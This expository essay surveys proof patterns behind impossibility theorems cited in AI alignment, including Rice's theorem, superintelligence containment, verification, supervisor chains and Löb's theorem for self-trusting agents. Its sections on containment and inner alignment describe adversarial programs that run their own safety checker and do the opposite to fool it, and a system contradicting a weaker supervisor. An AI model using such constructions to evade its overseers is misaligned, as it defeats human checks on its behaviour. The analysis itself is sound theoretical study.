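# Proof patterns behind impossibility results in AI alignment

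## What an impossibility proof needs, and four ways to build one

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a given kind meets every requirement in a given set. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent, mechanically listable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic settles every question in arithmetic. A few years later, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In economics, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no procedure can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of modest conditions.

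AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers have borrowed all three theorems and continue to add new ones. A recent example, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), concerns the gatekeeping of AI agents. Such results are appealing because a proof that no perfect safety test exists would save people from looking for one and would give regulators a reason not to demand one. But what a proof rules out is exact and often narrower than the theorem's name suggests, and how much narrower depends on the details of the proof.

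### A theorem about two voters

Every impossibility theorem has four parts. It concerns a class of objects, such as programs or voting rules. It specifies requirements and the range of situations in which the objects must meet them. The proof then supplies a witness, which is a particular program, hypothesis or set of votes on which the requirements cannot all be met.

*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives an example with a proof of a few lines. When two people vote between two options, A and B, no rule for determining the winner from their ballots can satisfy anonymity, neutrality and resolvability together. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. Neutrality means that swapping the names of the options on all the ballots also swaps the winner. Resolvability means that there is always exactly one winner.

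To prove it, suppose the first voter chooses A, the second chooses B, and the rule r selects A, so r(A, B) = A. If we swap A and B on both ballots, neutrality gives r(B, A) = B. But there is still one vote for each option, so anonymity gives r(B, A) = r(A, B) = A, which is a contradiction. If r selects B at the start instead, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

Two voters choosing between two candidates can fill in their ballots in four ways. A voting rule picks one of the two candidates as the winner in each case, so there are sixteen possible rules. The proof eliminates all sixteen with one witness, the split vote. The requirements don't conflict when the voters agree.

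An escape is a weakening of one assumption under which the impossibility no longer follows, and this theorem has several. Majority voting meets the other two requirements if the rule may declare a tie, and all three if a third voter joins. Giving up anonymity helps less, because only four of the sixteen rules are neutral, and each either copies one fixed voter or does the opposite of what that voter wants. The rules that copy a voter are dictatorships. They are degenerate cases, meaning uninteresting objects that are the only ones, or nearly the only ones, to meet the requirements.

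Another option is to weaken anonymity. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) requires only that every voter have equal influence over the outcome, and considers two standard measures of influence. On the Shapley–Shubik measure, a fair rule without ties exists for every number of voters except 2, 4, 8 and higher powers of two. On the Banzhaf measure, the only exceptions are 2, 4 and 8. With six voters, no tie-free rule is both anonymous and neutral, but there is one that gives every voter equal influence. With sixteen voters, a fair tie-free rule exists on the Banzhaf measure but not on the Shapley–Shubik measure, so whether fairness is possible depends on how "fair" is defined.

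*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends the idea from elections to chess tournaments, sports leagues and networks. If the data contain even one pair of players whom nothing distinguishes, no rule can always produce a strict ranking and also treat players alike. Feys compares this with Arrow's theorem and cautions that in both cases "no good way" means no rule that satisfies the listed axioms, and that people still run elections and break ties every day.

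The two-voter theorem states all its assumptions, but larger theorems may also depend on assumptions built into the mathematics. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) separates the goal that a theorem seems to rule out from the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, and the wider framework of the proof. Someone who wants to keep the goal can question any of the others. His main case comes from particle physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only trivially, without affecting each other. Work on the question largely stopped, but within a few years three groups, none of which set out to refute the theorem, had combined the two nontrivially in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had listed five conditions, but their proof also relied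 on a sixth, that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries. The three groups used a more general structure. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) collects further cases in which an impossibility proof failed because of its assumptions.

### The vocabulary of four fields

The theorems that alignment researchers cite come from logic, machine learning, voting theory and statistics, and they use some standard terms from each.

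A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out on an input. The program may finish or run forever. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. For every program in an ordinary programming language, some Turing machine computes the same thing, so a theorem about all Turing machines covers all programs. A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms and mechanical rules of inference. A statement is provable in the system if the rules lead from the axioms to it in finitely many steps. A system with false axioms can prove false statements, and one with too few axioms can leave true statements unprovable.

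In machine learning, a policy describes an agent's behaviour. It is a function from what the agent has observed to its next action, or to the probabilities of its possible next actions. A reward function describes an aim by assigning a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones.

A ranking is a list of options from best to worst. An aggregation rule takes one ranking from each person and returns a single ranking for the group, or sometimes only a winner.

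A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property being predicted. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, the base rate of default is 10 per cent. Predictions are calibrated if, among the cases given any probability p, a share p have the property. If a calibrated score gives each of 200 borrowers a 30 per cent chance of default, about 60 of them default.

### Four patterns of proof

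Most impossibility theorems in the alignment literature follow one of four proof patterns, which are reusable arguments with known ingredients and a known step that yields the contradiction.

A diagonalization proof assumes that a perfect checker exists, then constructs an object that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts about it. The construction often uses a fixed point, which in logic is a sentence equivalent to a statement about itself. An underdetermination proof gives two hypotheses that fit all the available evidence but disagree about what one wants to know, so no method can recover the answer from the evidence. A pivotal-voter proof changes ballots one at a time until the collective result flips, then uses the requirements to show that the voter at the flip has far too much power. A base-rate averaging proof writes the same average in two ways, once using calibration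 and once using error rates, and shows that the two expressions cannot agree for groups with different base rates.

The two-voter proof fits none of these four patterns, so the list is not exhaustive. It is a symmetry argument, a common type in voting theory. Like the four patterns, it uses a witness, the troublesome case. *No Go Theorems* (2013) observes that negative theorems often follow from a positive construction, and in each pattern most of the ingenuity goes into constructing the witness.

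### Earlier attempts at sorting

The closest existing classification is in the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021; published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023). It sorts several dozen results, some of them unproven conjectures, under five mechanisms. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation. Indistinguishability covers cases in which different causes produce the same data, so even unlimited data would not separate them. Induction covers the limits on generalizing from finite experience. Tradeoffs are conflicts between criteria, and intractability is a shortage of time, memory or other resources.

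Brcic and Yampolskiy trace these mechanisms to "capacity disparity", a mismatch in size between two domains, as when a finite set of observations has to select one model from an infinite set. Their introduction places all the theorems under this idea, but they later say only that the theorems are "mostly" related to it, which is the safer claim. A mismatch in size describes underdetermination well, because many hypotheses lead to the same evidence. It also fits diagonalization, at least in the many cases where the proof descends from Georg Cantor's argument that some infinite sets are larger than others. The survey's explanation for tradeoffs is that no single option is best on every criterion, which restates the conclusion without explaining it.

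The four patterns fall into three of the five mechanisms:

| Proof pattern | Example | Mechanism in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonalization and fixed points | Rice's theorem, on deciding what programs do | Deduction |
| Underdetermination | Limits on inferring preferences from behaviour | Indistinguishability |
| Pivotal voter | Arrow's theorem | Tradeoffs |
| Base-rate averaging | The fairness theorem, on risk scores for different groups | Tradeoffs |

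The last two rows are both labelled "tradeoff", but their proofs have little in common. Arrow's theorem constrains how a rule responds across many possible elections, and the pivotal-voter proof moves from one set of ballots to the next. The proof of the fairness theorem needs only one population and some arithmetic about averages. Someone hoping to prove a new result can learn from the label what the conclusion will look like, but not how to reach it.

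The line between induction and indistinguishability is also unclear. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe indistinguishability as a special case of induction. They classify one of their own new theorems as induction, although its proof sketch relies on an observer being unable to tell apart several explanations that fit the same decision. A later preprint, *The Alignment Trap* (2025), also classifies its results by outcome. It groups them into five "pillars" named for the obstacle an engineer meets, such as being unable to find a solution or unable to check one.

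Sorting impossibility proofs by technique has a precedent in distributed computing, the study of separate processes that coordinate by messages or shared memory. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) set out to read all the field's impossibility proofs and categorize them by the ideas they use. She found more than a hundred, called the plan "a bit too ambitious", and arranged her survey by problem area instead. She still listed the techniques, including symmetry arguments like the one about two voters, and found that they all rely on the fact that a process behaves the same way in two situations if it sees the same thing in both.

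An early proof by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard illustrates the point. They considered two processes that take turns using a resource and communicate only through one shared variable. They had a fair solution when the variable could take three values, and they proved that two values are too few. With only two, the variable must hold the same value in many different situations. In one, process 2 may be using the resource, and in another it may not need it, while process 1 is in the same internal state in both. Process 1 must then act the same way in both. If it goes ahead, it can collide with process 2 in the first situation; if it holds back, it can wait forever in the second, even though the resource is free. The argument closely resembles underdetermination, although it comes from a field with no preferences or hidden goals to infer.

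Lynch also reports that her own guesses about whether a task was possible were wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n processes need about n values of shared memory, and their failed attempts led them to an algorithm that used about half as many. Requirements can also be too strong. If a theorist requires a system to always grant a resource but forgets to require its users to give the resource back, the theorist will get an impossibility result "for trivial reasons".

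### Four questions to ask of a theorem

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any impossibility theorem that someone applies to AI:

1. What is the witness?
2. What does the theorem quantify over?
3. What is the cheapest escape?
4. What does the alignment reading add to the mathematics?

A theorem needs only one bad case as its witness, and the choice of witness matters because some bad cases are more common than others. Split votes between two people are common, but a program designed to contradict its own safety checker is much more unusual, and an engineer may be able to exclude it.

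A proof that no method works for every program leaves open whether some method works for the programs people actually write. The forum post *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety* makes this complaint about the survey's material. It calls for results that can guide research on provably safe systems and criticizes many theorems from computability theory as too general to help, because they do not show which restricted systems can be verified.

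The easiest way around an impossibility proof is to give up the assumption that matters least. For two voters, that is probably the ban on ties. In distributed computing, Lynch observes, developers who meet an impossibility proof often settle for a system that works with sufficiently high probability, and some of the proofs prompted new randomized algorithms. Brcic and Yampolskiy reach a similar view of AI safety, where the deductive theorems rule out 100 per cent guarantees but leave probabilistic ones attainable. Whether a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable depends on how much harm the remaining failures could do.

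The alignment reading is the step from the formal statement to a claim about AI systems, and the conclusion can depend mostly on this step. Yampolskiy has argued that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence, using a proof based on Gödel-style self-referential commands. In their joint survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof covers only explicit control, in which the system takes every order literally. They add that it applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. If so, the proof gives no reason to think that a machine is harder to control than a person, and the special danger of a superior intelligence needs a separate argument.

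## Deciding whether any given program is safe

A regulator might like a program that reads the code of any other program and reports whether it is safe. No such checker can exist if "safe" describes what the program does and the checker must always give a correct answer. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, whose proof uses diagonalization. Several authors have since used the theorem to argue that nobody can contain or align an advanced AI system.

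### The diagonal argument

The argument is easiest to see on a small table of zeros and ones:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, 1. Swapping zeros and ones gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which can't be a row of the table because it differs from row 1 at place 1, from row 2 at place 2, from row 3 at place 3 and from row 4 at place 4. The same trick works however the table is filled with zeros and ones, and it also works for a table with infinitely many rows and places.

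In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem share this structure. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates Lawvere's result using only sets and functions. Let T be a set of labels for both the rows and the places, and let Y be the set of possible entries. The function f gives the table, so f(t, s) is the entry at place t of row s. Let α be a function from Y to Y with no fixed point, which means that α(y) is never equal to y. In the table above, Y contains 0 and 1, and α swaps them. Now define

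g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

Then g is not a row of the table. If it were row s, its entry at place s would be f(s, s). By the definition of g, that entry is also α(f(s, s)). So α would leave f(s, s) unchanged, which is impossible because α has no fixed point.

The α that the argument needs exists whenever Y has at least two elements, so adding a third truth value doesn't avoid the problem. Some philosophers have tried to resolve the paradox of "this sentence is false" by calling the sentence meaningless. Yanofsky responds with a sentence that describes itself as false or meaningless. If that sentence is true, it is false or meaningless, and if it is false or meaningless, it is true.

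The argument does not need the diagonal. Yanofsky also proves a version in which g only has to differ from each row in at least one place. In the table above, we could change the entries at place 2 in row 1, place 1 in row 2, place 4 in row 3 and place 3 in row 4. The changed entries form 0, 0, 0, 0, which is not a row either.

### From halting to Rice's theorem

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In an infinite table, let the entry in row s and column t be 1 if program s eventually halts on input t, and 0 if it runs forever. By the diagonal argument, no program halts on exactly those numbers t for which program t runs forever on t.

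Someone with a perfect halting checker could write that impossible program, D. Given a number t, D runs the checker on program t with input t. D loops forever if the checker returns "halts" and stops if it returns "runs forever". D then halts on exactly the forbidden set of numbers, so the checker can't exist, and the witness is D running on its own number.

Rice's theorem extends this from halting to every non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no program can decide such a property correctly for all programs. His proof needs no new diagonal construction because it is a reduction, showing that a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem.

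The reduction for safety uses a two-line program. The first line runs an arbitrary program, program2, with no connection to the outside world. The second line calls an unsafe function. The computer reaches the second line only if program2 halts, so the whole program is unsafe exactly when program2 halts. We could therefore use a perfect safety checker to determine whether any given program halts.

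The general proof replaces the unsafe function with any program q that has a given non-trivial semantic property P. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks P. (If it has P, we use the opposite property instead.) We then write a new program that runs program2 to the end, discards the result and does whatever q does. If program2 halts, the new program computes the same thing as q, so it has P. If program2 runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks P. A checker for P would therefore again solve the halting problem.

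### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). In their model, the machine runs a program R on the state of the world D and acts on the output R(D). Containing it requires a control strategy that blocks R(D) when it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. Their proof uses the two-line program above, with HarmHumans() on the second line, to show that no procedure can predict harm for every R and D.

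They then assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that the state of the world can include any program as input. This lets them hold R fixed and vary only D, so the undecidability concerns a single system. If R can run any program in its input and can cause harm afterwards, no checker can determine in advance, for every D, whether R(D) will be harmful.

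Their requirement for containment is also very strict. Shutting the machine down permanently would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions. The proof rules out only predicting harm in advance. In their model, harm is an explicit operation, so a monitor could watch the program run and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans(), without knowing whether program2 halts. Real harmful actions carry no such label, and recognizing them is the hard part. Alfonseca and colleagues set that problem aside by assuming we already have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.

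They also claim, based on Rice's theorem, that we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence is probably not a semantic property. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. It might give the same answers as the real one, but we would hesitate to call it equally intelligent. If intelligence requires a certain speed, two programs can compute the same function while only one is intelligent, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox doesn't conclude that intelligence is decidable, since he also shows that some non-semantic properties are undecidable.

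No single method can determine whether Turing machines of every size halt, but people have worked through all the machines with five working states. Alfonseca and colleagues use these machines to illustrate how hard containment would be, arguing that if we cannot analyze such small machines, a superintelligence will be harder still. Their example comes from the search for "busy beavers". Among machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. In 2016, the best known five-state machine halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the record.

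### Inner alignment and the machine that fools its verifier

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to inner alignment, the question of whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers specified. The paper assumes that the specification is correct and represents it as a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input paired with the system's output.

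Suppose a verifier could decide this for every system. Melo and colleagues describe an adversary that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the adversary's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", then for at least one input the adversary produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only outputs that the judge approves. The construction is the same as program D, with alignment in place of halting, and it isn't circular because standard techniques let a program obtain its own code.

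The second half of their paper shows how to build aligned systems from a finite set of components proved aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. Every system engineers build from these is aligned, and they can build infinitely many different ones. Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture, because testing for it afterwards can't work on arbitrary systems.

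Their simplest example is a filter. A judge evaluates each output of the model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to approve. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided that the model always halts. The filter requires extra computation, and default outputs may make the system less accurate. Most of the difficulty is then in writing the judge. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss a series of acceptable replies that add up to something unacceptable. A language model that stops after each reply may also run forever when engineers place it in a loop to make an agent. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

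Melo and colleagues overstate what halting achieves when they write that guaranteeing it makes other non-trivial properties decidable. For example, a program meant to add two numbers a and b could first run some Turing machine M for a steps, then return a + b − 1 if M has halted and a + b otherwise. This program always finishes, and quickly, but it adds correctly for all numbers if and only if M never halts, and no procedure can decide that for every M. Halting is enough only if the length of the inputs is also limited. With inputs of L bits there are 2^L cases, which a computer could in principle check one by one. Melo and colleagues work out this case for neural networks.

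The adding program runs within a strict time limit, and "adds correctly within this time limit" is not a semantic property in Fox's sense. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this property, but it is still undecidable. Showing that the theorem doesn't apply to a property is only a small step towards a way of checking it.

### Self-modification and chains of supervisors

A safety certificate for one version of a system may be worthless after the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version, and considers rules whose result depends only on what the program computes. For such a rule, keeping the same safety status after the update is a semantic property of the program. If some programs have this property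 and others lack it, no procedure can decide it for all of them. He describes this as Rice's theorem "applied one level up", and this part of the argument is correct.

He then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when we know that the present version is. That doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a "safe" program is one that halts on every input, and the update produces a program that halts on no input except possibly 0, so the new version is never safe. The only undecidable question is whether the present version is safe, which his conclusion assumes we know.

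His conclusion holds for some other updates. Suppose that "safe" means halting on input 0, and that the new version does on every input what the old version did on input 1. Even if we know that the old version is safe, we can't infer whether the new one is. So whether his conclusion holds depends on which updates are possible, which designers can partly control. A system that changes only through operations like those of Melo and colleagues could keep changing and stay aligned. Gumbau Mezquita treats any such restriction as a loss of generality, so his claim that general systems can't keep their certificates is largely true by definition.

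He also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it audits will miss some violations, and that an equally powerful one is just as unverifiable as that system. The chain therefore always ends in an unverified supervisor.

Both halves of this argument have gaps. The theorem shows that no procedure can verify every powerful supervisor, but verifying a particular one may still be possible. The weak supervisors in the argument only observe outputs on a finite list of inputs, whereas a supervisor that reads code can establish from the single line "return a + b" that a program adds correctly for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

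### The objection that builders choose one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. It accepts that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers only need to check the programs they build. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, even though Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs.

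The objection is that in Rice's theorem, someone first fixes a checker and an opponent then picks a program to defeat it, whereas a builder picks the program and can choose one that is easy to check. For example, someone who wants to add two numbers writes "return a + b", which contains no arbitrary Turing machine. CSER observes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. In response to the assumption about simulating any Turing machine, it adds that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms.

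CSER cautions in its reply that a program can be predictable in principle and still be so complex that nobody foresees what it will do. It identifies this as a major source of risk.

Software engineers already rely on restricting what they write. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which limit the structure of programs so that a compiler can decide specific properties before the programs run. A type checker rejects some programs that would have worked, and the programmer then rewrites them.

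Proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in his 1998 thesis, takes this further. A supplier delivers a program with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making this the basis of AI safety, with hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be very hard, but checking one is easy. The paper cites a proof checker for the Metamath system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Even an untrusted AI could search for the proof, because a false one would fail the check.

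Requiring each program to come with a proof of safety also weakens the argument about supervisors, because the proof checker can be far simpler than the system it helps to show is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the checker rejects every program without a proof, including many safe ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated an appeal to formal verification and replied that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas engineers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But people can still prove things about a particular program written in such a language. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers built together with formal proofs of its properties, though they add that this took "gargantuan effort".

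### Three replies to the objection

One reply is that a generally useful AI system may have to run arbitrary programs. AI agents already write and run code, and they would be much less useful if they couldn't. A partial solution is a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A web browser runs scripts from strangers, and its developers need to show that no script can get at the user's files. One proof about the browser would cover every script, so the developers don't need to predict what each one will do. Sandboxing works less well when the job itself requires dangerous powers. An agent that maintains a hospital's records has to be able to change them, and whether a given change does harm depends on what the agent's code computes.

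Another reply is that engineers don't write a neural network the way they write a browser. Training sets its internal numbers automatically, so no programmer had a reason to think each part correct. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this. They say language models look "far too messy" to verify easily, and they expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks. Instead, an AI might write conventional code, or researchers might extract a network's algorithms through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. They concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers say would be too late.

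This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify current systems, but undecidability doesn't cause it. A single pass through a typical network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations on an input of limited size, so questions about that pass are decidable. They are hard because the network is large and lacks any structure that a proof could follow.

The third reply is that even a single program must be safe in every situation it might meet. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and calls an unsafe function if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and contains no arbitrary subprogram, but proving it safe would also prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. The safety of a single program can therefore be hard to settle, and by Gödel's theorem some claims of this kind have no proof in a given formal system.

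To prove an AI system safe, we would also need a formal description of its environment and of what counts as harm. The proof would cover only the situations in that description. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend beginning with goals that are easy to specify, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials. "Don't harm humans" is much further from being formally specified. The difficulty of writing such descriptions would remain even if someone found a way to decide whether any program halts, so impossibility theorems based on diagonalization are poor evidence for it.

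### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Someone with enough time could therefore decide whether it halts. Tegmark and Omohundro draw the optimistic conclusion from finiteness that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

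That is true in principle, but the only proof may be a list of every state. Melo and colleagues note that one megabit of memory already allows about 2^1,000,000 states, and they suggest 2^80 as a more realistic limit. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a fixed finite system can be intractable in the worst case, if a standard conjecture about computational difficulty is correct. He also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that the problem becomes undecidable again if a safety guarantee has to hold for every possible finite hardware configuration. A builder who knows which computers the system will run on does not need such a guarantee.

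A weaker form of the diagonal argument still applies. To contradict a checker, a program needs enough time and memory to run it. So if a checker always answers "safe" or "unsafe" within some time limit, it is wrong about some program that takes only slightly longer than the checker. The program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This is a more realistic worry for AI oversight than the original theorem, because supervisors may well have less computing power than the systems they supervise. The argument still requires the supervised system to have the checker's code and an incentive to contradict it, and developers can try to prevent both.

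### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

The easiest way around the impossibility result is to let the checker answer "don't know". This differs from the third truth value that failed to rescue the liar sentence, because "don't know" makes no claim about the program that its behavior could falsify. A program can falsify the verdict "safe" by doing something unsafe, or "unsafe" by behaving well.

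A checker can always finish and never make a false claim if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The simplest one gives that answer every time. Better ones settle many programs, but each leaves infinitely many unsettled. If a checker left only finitely many, someone could add a list of the correct answers for them, and the result would be the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out. Researchers can therefore keep improving a checker, but it will never settle every program.

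How much this matters depends on which programs a checker can't decide. It matters little if one of them is an adding program with an arbitrary Turing machine inside. But if Tegmark and Omohundro are right about neural networks, a checker also couldn't decide whether today's language models are safe, and a rule that only systems proven safe may run would ban them. Rice's theorem doesn't show whether better tools or different designs would change that.

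## Trusting a reasoner's own conclusions

A checker that may answer "don't know" can be sound, meaning that it never makes a false claim. Whether it can also prove its own soundness matters when an AI system must decide whether to rely on another system that reasons the same way, such as an upgraded version of itself. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used it in 2013 to argue that an agent that acts only on proof can't approve a successor like itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a closely related construction to show that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good as people at reasoning, as they define those terms.

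### Sentences about their own provability

Formulas of arithmetic are finite strings of symbols, so we can number them as we numbered programs. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers, and a formula can indirectly describe itself. The diagonal lemma makes this precise. For every property F that the language can express, there is a sentence ψ for which the system proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

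Here ↔ means "is true exactly when" and ⌜ψ⌝ is the number of ψ. To build ψ, let d(n) be the number of the sentence formed by putting the number n into formula n. The formula F(d(x)) has some number k, and putting k into it gives the sentence F(d(k)), which is ψ. Since ψ is formed by putting k into formula k, d(k) is the number of ψ itself. In a table with formulas as rows and numbers as columns, ψ is on the diagonal.

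Now take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, let F be the property of having no proof in T. The lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because T can check any actual proof, and □G contradicts G. So if T is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true. T can't refute G either, as long as T never proves that a proof exists when none does. (J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.)

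The second incompleteness theorem is that T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The argument above shows that if T is consistent, then G is true, and T can prove this implication. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent T can do.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. It could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable. Löb showed that it is provable, as a special case of a general theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. (The arrow → means "implies".)

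The proof uses three facts about provability:

- Checking: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Combining: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Introspection: T proves □A → □□A.

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", and T can then prove each of these lines:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
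| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Checking, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Combining, used twice on line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Introspection |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | Checking, from line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

A consistent T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, so the implication is of no use. For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture outright. We would like T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this would amount to T proving that its own theorems are true, but T would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

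This is no reason to doubt T. Mathematicians generally believe that everything the standard axioms of arithmetic prove is true. As far as anyone knows, they are right, but those axioms cannot prove this belief.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. The hope is that safety properties will tile, because a safe AI system is of little use if it rewrites itself into an unsafe one.

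Suppose an agent takes an action only if system T proves that the action is good, meaning that it serves the agent's goal. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The successor will meet situations that the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take. Building the successor would be pointless if the first agent could predict all of its actions. The first agent therefore has to base its trust on general facts about the successor, a requirement that Demski and colleagues call the Vingean Principle.

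The first agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is good. To approve the successor, it must be able to infer "b is good" from "T proves that b is good" for every b the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it already proves to be good. The first agent also can't show that the successor will never find a proof that a bad action is good. That would require proving that some statement has no proof in T, which would establish T's consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

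So the agent can't approve a successor exactly as reliable as itself. If it found a proof that b is good, it would do b, but it can't approve in advance another agent's doing b based on the same proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that edits its own code. Ideally, the machine would establish that everything it proves after the change will be true, but it can't even establish this about its current reasoning.

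Two different systems also cannot solve the problem by proving each other consistent. Suppose that T proves S consistent and S proves T consistent. If T were inconsistent, S could prove this from the contradiction in T. Since S also proves T consistent, S would be inconsistent too. T can therefore prove that if T is inconsistent, so is S. Since T also proves S consistent, T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent. The same argument shows that S is inconsistent.

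A simple solution in *Paradoxes of rational agency* is to forbid the second agent from acting, which reduces it to a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent then checks each proof itself, as a computer does with proof-carrying code, so it doesn't need to trust the assistant in general. For a self-modifying machine, the equivalent is to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the first agent has to be present for every decision, which is impossible if the successor works far away or replaces it.

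Today's language models don't wait for a proof before acting, so none of this describes how they behave. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for one idealized design, chosen because proof seemed the strongest guarantee available. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.
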